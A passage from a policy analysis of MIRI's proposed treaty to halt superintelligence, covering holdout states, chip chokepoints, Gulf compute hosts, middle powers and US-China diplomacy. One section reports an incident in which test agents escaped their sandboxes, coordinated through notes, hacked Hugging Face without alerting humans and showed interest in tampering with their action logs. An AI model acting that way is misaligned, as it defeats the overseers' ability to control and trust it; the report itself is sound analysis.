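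Iran's leaders have nevertheless thought about a treaty like MIRI's. In August 2024 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, warned that powerful states would set up an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, and that Iran would need its permission to use parts of the technology. This is a fair description of how MIRI's draft agreement would look to a country subject to its controls. Khamenei concluded that Iran should master AI before such an agency was set up.

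Iran's experience with inspectors would make it harder to persuade to join a ban. It hid nuclear facilities for years, until exiles exposed them in 2002. Under the 2015 nuclear deal it capped enrichment and admitted inspectors, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and late that year inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of its uranium enriched to 60%.

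An American negotiator would see Iran as a country that hid things from inspectors, though an Iranian negotiator could answer that Iran had kept a deal that America broke. Iran would want a promise of no further attacks, but signing would not provide one because the draft agreement lets members strike one another's AI facilities as a last resort.

### Denying chips

The draft's first measure against non-members is to keep chips away from them. In its reply to critics, MIRI argues that many of the dangers disappear if a holdout has no chips. Besides TSMC and ASML, it points to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the special memory that AI chips need. If America's allies and China all belonged to the coalition, no outsider could make modern AI hardware, and existing chips would wear out.

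Whether that is enough depends on how fast outsiders' algorithms improve. If a tenth of a holdout's chips fail each year, its researchers need to make the remaining chips only about 11% more effective each year to keep its effective computing power constant. Algorithms historically improved threefold a year, but with the whole world working on them. If a lone holdout managed 1.5-fold, its effective computing power would grow by 35% a year and twentyfold in a decade. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it thinks a state short of compute would need many years. The halt might last for decades, which may be long enough.

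This is why MIRI wants the research ban to follow people across borders. Members would discourage AI experts from travelling to rogue states, threaten to arrest anyone who did banned work there, and pay former developers to do safer research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Paying 10,000 of them $500,000 a year would cost $5 billion annually, much less than the leading companies spend on chips.

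### Sanctions and rewards

If a holdout carried on, the next steps would be trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI adds import bans on AI services from outside the coalition. These measures would worry a country that trades freely, but Russia, North Korea and Iran have already experienced most of them. Russia can also veto any Security Council resolution. In March 2024 it used its veto to shut down the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

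MIRI calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with such states. North Korea is an odd choice, because sanctions made it poorer but it now has dozens of warheads. The world has so far lived with a nuclear North Korea, but MIRI thinks a single superintelligence would be fatal, so punishing the builder afterwards would be useless.

Rewards look more promising than further sanctions because these countries are already heavily sanctioned. MIRI proposes supervised access to the coalition's computers, technical help, and help with monitoring costs for poorer members. The three countries also have a lot to gain from sanctions relief, but Western governments imposed those sanctions over Ukraine, missiles and uranium, and would have to decide whether a signature on the AI ban was worth giving up their leverage on those issues.

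### Sabotage

The main precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to America and Israel that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. The sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program, but years later Israel and America still resorted to bombing.

Delaying an AI project is also useful, particularly if the project is close to success. But an attack on computers can look like the start of a war. Under the annotated treaty, members must avoid housing AI chips with other computers, but a holdout has no such duty. If Russia ran an AI project and part of its military command in the same building, its generals might mistake a cyberattack on the project for an attempt to blind them before a war.

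To limit this danger, the treaty requires the attacker to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. But the attacker can delay publication for security reasons, and a frightened government would most need the explanation in the first hours.

### Force

The treaty's members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but non-members have made no such promise. The treaty relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject strikes against distant threats. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including America, condemned it unanimously. Iraq then pursued the bomb in secret and on a larger scale.

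Iran has no nuclear weapons, yet the strikes of 2025 did not end the dispute with it, and a wider conflict followed in 2026. Striking North Korea would be far more dangerous. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Russia also promised it military help in a 2024 treaty, which covers joint AI research too, and China has had a defence pact with it since 1961. If America bombed a data centre near Pyongyang, North Korea could ask China, the other leader of the coalition, to defend it.

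Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The annotated treaty treats a superintelligence built by an outsider as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Taken literally, this means that a strike that cut a Russian project's chance of producing a superintelligence from 10% to 5% would make sense only if it carried less than a 5% chance of starting such an exchange. No president could be confident that the risk was that low, and a president who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated would accept only a much lower risk.

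Russian and North Korean leaders can make the same calculation and may conclude that nobody would attack them. The Clinton administration drew up plans to strike North Korea's reactor in 1994 but settled for negotiation, even though North Korea had not yet tested a bomb.

### What China could do

China could probably do more to contain Russia, North Korea and Iran than American bombing could. It is Russia's largest trading partner, accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, and bought about nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports before the 2026 war. Most importantly, Huawei is the only plausible large supplier of AI chips to a country that America has cut off, so denying chips to these three states would have little effect if China stayed outside the coalition.

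China's record of using this influence is mixed. In 2017 it voted for severe UN sanctions on North Korea and sharply cut imports from the country, but in 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing new sanctions. China has generally preferred a nuclear North Korea to a collapsed one, because a collapse could send refugees to its border and perhaps bring American troops close to it. It would apply more pressure if Chinese leaders believed that a North Korean superintelligence could kill people in Beijing.

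The United States would also have to trust how China used its influence. MIRI warns that members could secretly move research into non-member states. If American intelligence found thousands of Huawei chips in a Siberian data centre, it would have to work out whether Russia had smuggled them, Huawei had sold them without permission, or China was running its own project there.

### Can the coalition contain them?

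Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by America and China could bring other developers in or suppress their work. Critics reply that one holdout is enough to ruin the agreement, and that stopping the holdout could start a war. MIRI partly agrees, because it thinks a single careless project outside the coalition could undo everyone else's restraint.

For the first several years, MIRI's argument is probably stronger than its critics'. Russia, North Korea and Iran could not reach the frontier of AI development alone, and with China in the coalition they would struggle to buy what they need to get there. The critics' argument gets stronger as algorithms improve, and it is strongest for Russia, which has the most talent of the three and which no country can safely bomb.

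Fear of a holdout could also break the agreement before any holdout came close to building superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that members who doubted they could stop a rogue project might abandon the halt and race to build superintelligence themselves. A few alarming intelligence reports about Russia could lead an American president to do this, even without proof that Russia was about to succeed, if advisers thought China was reading the same reports.

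That makes it worth offering Russia large concessions to join. As a member, Russia would have to admit inspectors and could no longer act as a partner to North Korea and Iran, and it would have less reason to protect them at the United Nations. A seat on the treaty's Council might be the smallest concession Moscow would accept, but America and China would then need Russian consent for every challenge inspection, including those in Russia.

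## Gulf states and other countries that host computing power

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy, with American permission, the kind of chips that Russia or North Korea would have to smuggle in. They are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. Neither Gulf state leads in AI, and both plan to rent much of their computing power to foreign companies. An AI company that could no longer train models at home might try to train them there. A halt would also reduce the value of the chips these countries have bought, which gives them a reason to resist one.

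### What the Gulf states are building

The biggest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first phase, Stargate UAE, will use 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, leads the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

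Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The state oil company Aramco has a 49% stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reports in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) ("Gulf data-centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war").

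So far Humain has far less than that. Its AMD chips are already serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips, with 50 megawatts of that for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Its loans in November were worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies reports that $293 million will buy chips for about 25 megawatts and $373 million will pay for grid connections big enough for 1 gigawatt. If a halt came soon, Saudi Arabia would have a lot of spare grid capacity, which a factory could use, and relatively few spare chips.

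The 84 megawatts will power about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would power about 64,000. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra roughly is, that is 160,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as at Horinger in China. The full Abu Dhabi campus would have around 4 million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

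At the chip speeds in the draft agreement, the UAE's first 200 megawatts of computing capacity could reach the legal cap on training in under two hours and finish a run a thousand times larger in about ten weeks. That makes the UAE a more capable potential holdout than any of the three states that usually worry American planners, although it would still need researchers to design the run.

### The terms of American approval

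In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

In July 2026, Washington allowed the UAE to buy many more advanced AI chips, after the UAE had helped the United States in the war with Iran. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) ("US allows UAE to buy advanced AI chips in bulk") reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal. The UAE had wanted this permission for years, so Emirati officials have probably concluded that the United States allows chip sales to countries that take its side.

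Approvals and plans are much easier to count than chip deliveries. Microsoft gave one of the few public figures in November 2025, when it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. That equals about 6,800 H100s.

### Malaysia and India

Malaysia mainly hosts computers for foreign companies, which own most of those in Johor, the state next to Singapore. In 2025 the research firm DC Byte put Johor's working data-centre capacity at about 580 megawatts, with nearly ten times as much planned.

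Many of the customers are Chinese. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the servers could reach the draft's cap in about five days. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. Since November 2026, American licensing rules have covered both chips going to Malaysia and computing power rented to Chinese companies.

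Under a halt, Malaysia could lose its Chinese tenants even if they only wanted to run existing models. Chinese companies rent computing power there largely because export controls stop them from buying the chips for use at home, and the draft agreement would normally let them buy those chips.

India is a newer host and could more easily refuse to join a halt. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a site in Visakhapatnam. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory. It faced sanctions for testing nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it. An Indian government could reasonably expect Washington and Beijing to eventually offer it better terms if it stayed out of a halt they ran.

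### The UAE under the draft agreement

The UAE would have 120 days to register its chips and put them in monitored buildings. This requirement would cover almost all of its chips, since Scher and colleagues give a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring.

The draft would gather chips into fewer, known places, which conflicts with the UAE's plans for surviving another war. Iran damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April its armed forces published a video with a map of the Stargate UAE construction site, whose location had not been public. Emirati officials now want to spread later phases around the country, putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, according to The Straits Times. Inspectors might also find it hard to tell whether a data centre was built underground to protect it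 from Iranian missiles or to evade inspection.

Training would be much more restricted. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the cap. A new Emirati model trained with a hundredth of that computation would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The United States gave the UAE chips on the understanding that the UAE would keep China out of its AI industry, so both governments would have to reverse that policy to let a Chinese inspector into an American-run building in Abu Dhabi.

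Much of what the UAE wants to do with AI depends on running existing models, which would stay legal under a halt. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced models. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi cover work such as handling permits and investments (Stanciuc, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, 2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also hopes to sell AI services abroad, which a halt would still allow (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026).

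### How much income would survive

Suppose the finished Stargate UAE earns $10 billion a year by renting out its chips. This figure is hypothetical, but it is conservative compared with the roughly $13 billion a year per gigawatt in Oracle's reported contract with OpenAI. A halt would end the income from training large models, and it would probably also lower rental prices, because AI companies everywhere would have idle chips to rent out.

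| Share of chip time used for large training runs and research | Income left if rents hold | If rents fall 30% | If rents fall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 billion | $5.6 billion | $4 billion |
| 40% | $6 billion | $4.2 billion | $3 billion |
| 70% | $3 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.5 billion |

Which row fits the UAE is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on running models for users. That would put OpenAI as a whole in the bottom row. But Ellison describes a site that mostly serves users, so 20% to 40% seems more likely for the UAE. If rents fell 30%, about half the income would remain. If G42 then found new users for the idle chips at the lower rent, its income would recover to $7 billion.

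The UAE might not lose money even at half the income, or $5 billion a year. Spread over five years, a $30 billion site costs $6 billion a year, plus perhaps $1 billion for electricity and staff, which would leave the UAE $2 billion short each year. But owners write chips off quickly because better ones keep arriving, and the draft restricts research into better chips. If the site stayed competitive for eight years, the yearly cost would fall to $4.75 billion and the UAE would roughly break even, ignoring interest and broken chips.

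The larger losses would come from projects the UAE has not finished building or paying for. There might never be customers for the other four gigawatts of the campus. Funds in the region are also reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Investors in a round that large are paying for models that a halt would forbid.

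### What hosts could demand

A host country can bargain if it has an alternative to American AI chips, and that alternative is Huawei. Malaysia briefly turned to Huawei in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of the company's AI chips. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, after American officials noticed it. Huawei also has few chips to spare.

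Once China joined a halt, even the option of buying from Huawei would mostly disappear, because the company could no longer sell freely to countries outside the agreement. Host countries therefore have much more leverage before the United States and China sign than afterwards. They could use it to ask for guarantees while Washington still worries about losing them to China.

The Gulf states also depend on America for protection. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked the base during the war. An Emirati government that expects more Iranian missiles is unlikely to defy Washington over training runs. It would probably sign a ban if America did, and negotiate over what it would get in return.

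Host countries may not demand much in return for joining. The imaginary site made a profit of $3 billion a year before the halt, and an American government that wanted a treaty badly enough could replace that profit by steering business there. Besides the rewards that the draft already offers members, the UAE might ask for air defences for its registered sites, or a promise that American companies would keep renting those sites. Malaysia has less leverage, but it could ask for the same right to buy chips as everyone else.

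Host countries would be harder to manage if the United States halted development alone, or if an agreement collapsed. American companies might then offer to move their training to the Gulf, and a government with half-empty data centres would have a strong incentive to accept.

### Middle powers that want limits

Many countries that cannot win the race have more to gain from stopping it. In the simple game, a country that expects the winner to dominate it scores −10 if somebody wins safely and −100 if somebody loses control. It should prefer a halt at any level of risk, as long as the halt lowers its score by less than 10. A close American ally such as the UAE might expect a share of the benefits and score perhaps 3 if somebody wins safely. If a halt did not affect its score, it would still prefer one when the risk of losing control was above about 3%. If lost business from the halt lowered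 its score by 1, that threshold would rise to about 4%.

Some of these governments have begun to act together. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included the UAE, Bahrain and Singapore, which all host data centres. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could grow into something like the inspectorate in MIRI's draft, but the signatories did not ask for a ban.

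In November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed a declaration in Paris promising a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, and they would have been very unlikely to do so if the declaration had threatened to stop their work.

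Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Alex Amadori and other colleagues, proposes that middle powers start a coalition without the superpowers. Members would ban superintelligence development in their own countries, check each other's compliance, and restrict trade with countries that kept developing it. The pressure would increase as more countries joined, until even a superpower would lose a lot by staying out.

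Britain has come closest to a real debate on a ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a treaty. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. No national government appears to have endorsed an outright ban.

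### Could they bind Washington or Beijing?

The United States and China did not sign the September call, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) asks whether rules without them can work. The day after the call appeared, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman writes that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on others, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

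Past campaigns to ban weapons are not encouraging. Canada led 122 countries in signing a treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, China and Russia have never joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Supporters of a coalition can reply that middle powers control much of what goes into an AI chip, whereas they did not control the supply of landmines or warheads.

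| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Did its government sign the September call? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker, using optics from Zeiss in Germany | Both did |
| Factories for the most advanced AI chips | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | No |
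| Light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them | Mainly Japanese companies, including JSR and Tokyo Electron | No |
| Chip design and design software | Mainly Nvidia, Synopsys and Cadence in the United States | No |

The Dutch government could in principle stop ASML from supplying or servicing machines for any factory that makes chips for AI developers outside the coalition. But America could retaliate by cutting off the light sources for those machines, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military support, and Taiwan would risk its survival by defying America.

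A cut-off would also work slowly, because the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips could keep training models on them for years. China already cannot buy ASML's best machines, so at first an embargo would mainly hurt the United States. That could narrow the American lead and make an equal halt easier to negotiate, though an American president would more likely treat the embargo as a hostile act by allies.

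The chokepoints are therefore a weak tool for forcing the superpowers to stop, but they would be very useful for enforcing a halt both had accepted. Until then, middle powers could achieve more by regulating the chips in their own territory. The UAE, Bahrain and Singapore have already called for verification, and they could start by registering their large clusters and refusing to host training runs above an agreed size. An American or Chinese company trying to escape limits at home would then have fewer places to go. The UAE would find this easier to promise now, while most of its campus is unbuilt, than after it has paid for five gigawatts of chips.

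## What could change a government's position

The UAE or Singapore could register its chips on its own, but a halt would work only if the US and Chinese governments both wanted one, and neither does yet. Both have changed their positions on other dangers, and the table lists five ways they might do so again.

| Route | Who would have to act | Main cost | Sign that it was working |
|---|---|---|---|
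| Domestic conviction | China's leaders and their scientific advisers | Years of study, then slower AI development | An official estimate of the damage uncontrolled AI could do inside China |
| A serious accident | Nobody can plan one, but both governments can prepare to investigate it together | The harm itself | Beijing restricts a Chinese laboratory afterwards |
| Expert contact | Scientists and former officials | Little money, some political risk for those who take part | Negotiators adopt a limit that the experts drafted |
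| Small steps | Both governments | Admitting weaknesses to a rival | One government warns the other before the press has the story |
| An explicit offer | The US president, and Congress if chips are included | Giving up the race, and some votes | Beijing answers with terms of its own |

### How China came to believe in climate change

Kyle Chan's *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) describes how Beijing came to take climate change seriously after treating it as mostly someone else's problem. China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding emissions cuts for years. In the 1980s and 1990s, its peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%, and officials feared that limits on emissions would slow growth. President Hu Jintao said in 2007 that rich countries should cut first. Some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon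 conspiracy" to hold China back, much as the Global Times later called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook.

Chan dates the change to the late 2000s. In 2006, after four years of study, twelve government agencies published a national assessment of what a warmer climate would do to China. They concluded that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy stopped, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan thinks the government really believes climate change is a threat, because a government that cared only about energy security would not work so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance.

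Chinese leaders had another reason to cut emissions, because coal smoke was also polluting their cities. The Wire China reports that recent policy favours industrial upgrading over tighter emissions limits, mainly because the economy is weak. But China has maintained its climate commitment despite American indifference. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, contrasts Xi's promise to the UN in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7% to 10% by 2035 with Trump's claim at the same assembly that climate change was a con job.

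Chan advises presenting AI safety to Chinese policymakers as a domestic priority. He argues that they can worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or runaway systems without expecting superintelligence soon. That seems right, but a government could worry about all of these and still want only better monitoring.

The comparison with climate policy is weaker for a ban. Clean energy gave China solar panels, batteries and electric cars to export, whereas a ban would close off the most advanced part of the AI industry. Governments can measure the damage from droughts years before the worst arrives, but there might be no such warning before a superintelligence causes harm. China also never let outsiders set limits on its emissions or inspect them. It resisted international verification at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its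 own target. Finally, a country that cuts its emissions helps a little even if others don't, while one that halts AI development alone may achieve nothing.

The climate route was also slow. If China began a similar four-year assessment of AI in 2027, the results would arrive in 2031, about when the next five-year plan begins.

### What the accidents of 2026 changed

An accident in another country can frighten a government into changing its position within days. On 16 March 2011, five days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, China's cabinet suspended approvals for new reactors. It resumed them in October 2012, once officials were satisfied with their own safety checks.

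The closest AI equivalent so far is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. ChinaTalk summarises the later findings of OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers had given about 1,200 AI agents a hacking test that included impossible tasks. Agents found ways out of their test environments, left notes for each other, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. None of them alerted a human. According to METR, at least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

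Chinese media covered this story in two ways. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran a sober report saying that researchers could no longer avoid asking how to stop agents that amplify risk by working together, but it suggested no policies. Other outlets focused on GLM-5.2, the Zhipu model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack after American models refused to process the data. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, quoted an expert who blamed structural flaws in America's closed approach. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigations closely, saw no evidence that open models had done much to stop the attack while it was happening.

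Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, wrote that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an AI agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed on the last attempt. He wanted hard limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access. These limits would restrict how companies use agents but would not stop them from training stronger ones.

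The timing suggests that the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident did little to change either government's position. Xi warned about loss of control on 17 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident the following Tuesday, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). The two governments had agreed to hold AI talks in May. The incident may have encouraged them to choose a warning channel as their first project. Chinese standards-writers have since covered reports of models escaping containment, but neither government limited training.

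Sheehan told Thompson that Chinese leaders don't treat each new event as a sign of approaching AGI, which may help explain this. In the simple game, a leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% would race. An accident would raise that estimate above the 9% threshold only if it seemed about twice as likely in a world where superintelligence ends in catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. If the leader also dislikes being stuck in second place, the threshold is 14% and the accident has to seem three times as likely. A leader who blames the accident on OpenAI's carelessness learns little about Chinese systems and gains a reason to stop the Americans from building superintelligence first.

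An accident involving a Chinese model on a Chinese network would be harder to dismiss. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how a Californian security firm simulated a major breach of WeChat, the app that much of Chinese daily life depends on. Tencent has since dealt with the weakness. But people directed the simulation, so it supports Beijing's existing fear of misuse more than MIRI's fear of AI acting without human direction.

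### Why warnings of extinction travel badly

In America, a resignation caused more alarm than the hacking did. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing in a post viewed 170 million times that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. Smith argues that someone needs to make China "properly scared" too.

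Chinese readers have seen warnings that AI could destroy humanity. David Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared it could happen this decade. According to The Straits Times, such talk feels remote and Western to many people in China.

Chinese suspicion of American motives is probably a bigger obstacle than unfamiliarity. Irene Zhang writes in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and polls to explain what American AI leaders say, and often miss that the leaders mean it. When she explained Amodei's reasoning about democracy and AI to a well-informed Chinese acquaintance, he found it almost too simple to believe. Chinese engineers used to feel closer to their American counterparts, but Zhang finds that they are starting to attribute American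 warnings to anti-Chinese ideology.

According to ChinaTalk, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster CCTV, called Anthropic's mixture of beliefs an "American disease" in August. The channel also asked for a scientific definition of safety threats that China and the United States could both accept, which could give negotiators a starting point.

Public opinion gives Beijing little reason to stop. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Qian doubts that this is simple enthusiasm. She argues that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned to treat disruption as something they could only adapt to. If she is right, the Chinese public might readily accept a halt but would be unlikely to demand one.

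alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, adds some cultural barriers: the importance of face, a deep cynicism about other people's motives, and a nationalism rooted in memories of humiliation by foreigners. The author, who left China at four, labels these as intuitions and anecdotes. They are still a fair warning about how a request from Americans to give up a powerful technology might sound.

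The argument that a ban would also stop foreign rivals might persuade a government more than warnings of extinction. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared post that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He thought Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Extinction is not his main worry, but a ban would address much of what worries him, because it would also stop Anthropic from building a superintelligence. Chinese scientists could make that case at home more credibly than any American.

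### What the experts have agreed on

Chinese and American specialists have discussed these dangers for years without their governments taking part. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*. Each side has issued three reports on AI terminology. A treaty needs shared definitions, so these reports are useful even if they seem a small result for seven years of talks. Some terms are hard to translate, such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

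Xiao Qian writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their politics. She proposes stronger channels for reporting major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Her colleague Sun Chenghao lists loss of control among the risks that neither country can handle alone. Neither Xiao nor Sun proposes a limit on how capable AI may become.

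Scientists went further in March 2024, when a group that included Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule covers something close to the process MIRI most wants to stop, though a laboratory could claim to comply if its staff approved each round of self-improvement.

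Three American researchers, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI. According to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), Beall used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how developers might supervise systems too complex for people to check alone. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, presented a method borrowed from intelligence agencies for spotting early signs that an AI is slipping out of control. They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they reported no agreed text, and Elmgren's and Kelly's contributions were about managing advanced AI better.

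Expert contact has influenced Beijing before, but slowly. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA, China's AI safety body, founded in 2025, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Some of them have access to the leadership. Gao Wen, the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI by 2024, had written about catastrophic risks, according to Carnegie. Expert contact costs very little, so it is worth continuing even if it is unlikely to lead to a ban.

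### Small steps or an immediate halt

The unofficial talks point towards a sequence in which the two governments first warn each other of incidents, then test models together, and only later set limits. In the annotated treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI advises against starting with smaller steps. It thinks the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubts that it will become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI is preparing proposals for governments that insist on going slowly, and the later draft agreement includes a phased route.

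The opposing view is that neither government can accept inspectors until it trusts the other more. Sun points to the lack of strategic trust and the difficulty of verification, and recommends starting where secrets matter least. Xiao adds a reason to begin with incident reports: as AI systems become more opaque, a government may mistake another country's malfunction for an attack. A warning could therefore prevent a war even if it never led to a treaty.

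This dispute depends in large part on how much time is left. Suppose an immediate offer of a halt has a 10% chance of success, and a gradual approach has a 50% chance if nobody builds a superintelligence first. The table shows the gradual approach's overall chance of producing a halt in time.

| Yearly chance that someone builds superintelligence first | Gradual route taking two years | Gradual route taking four years |
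|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 41% |
| 15% | 36% | 26% |
| 25% | 28% | 16% |
| 40% | 18% | 6% |

With these invented numbers, a four-year route is better than the immediate offer unless the yearly chance is above about a third. A two-year route is better unless the yearly chance is above 55%. MIRI's objection is therefore strong against a slow process but much weaker against a quick one.

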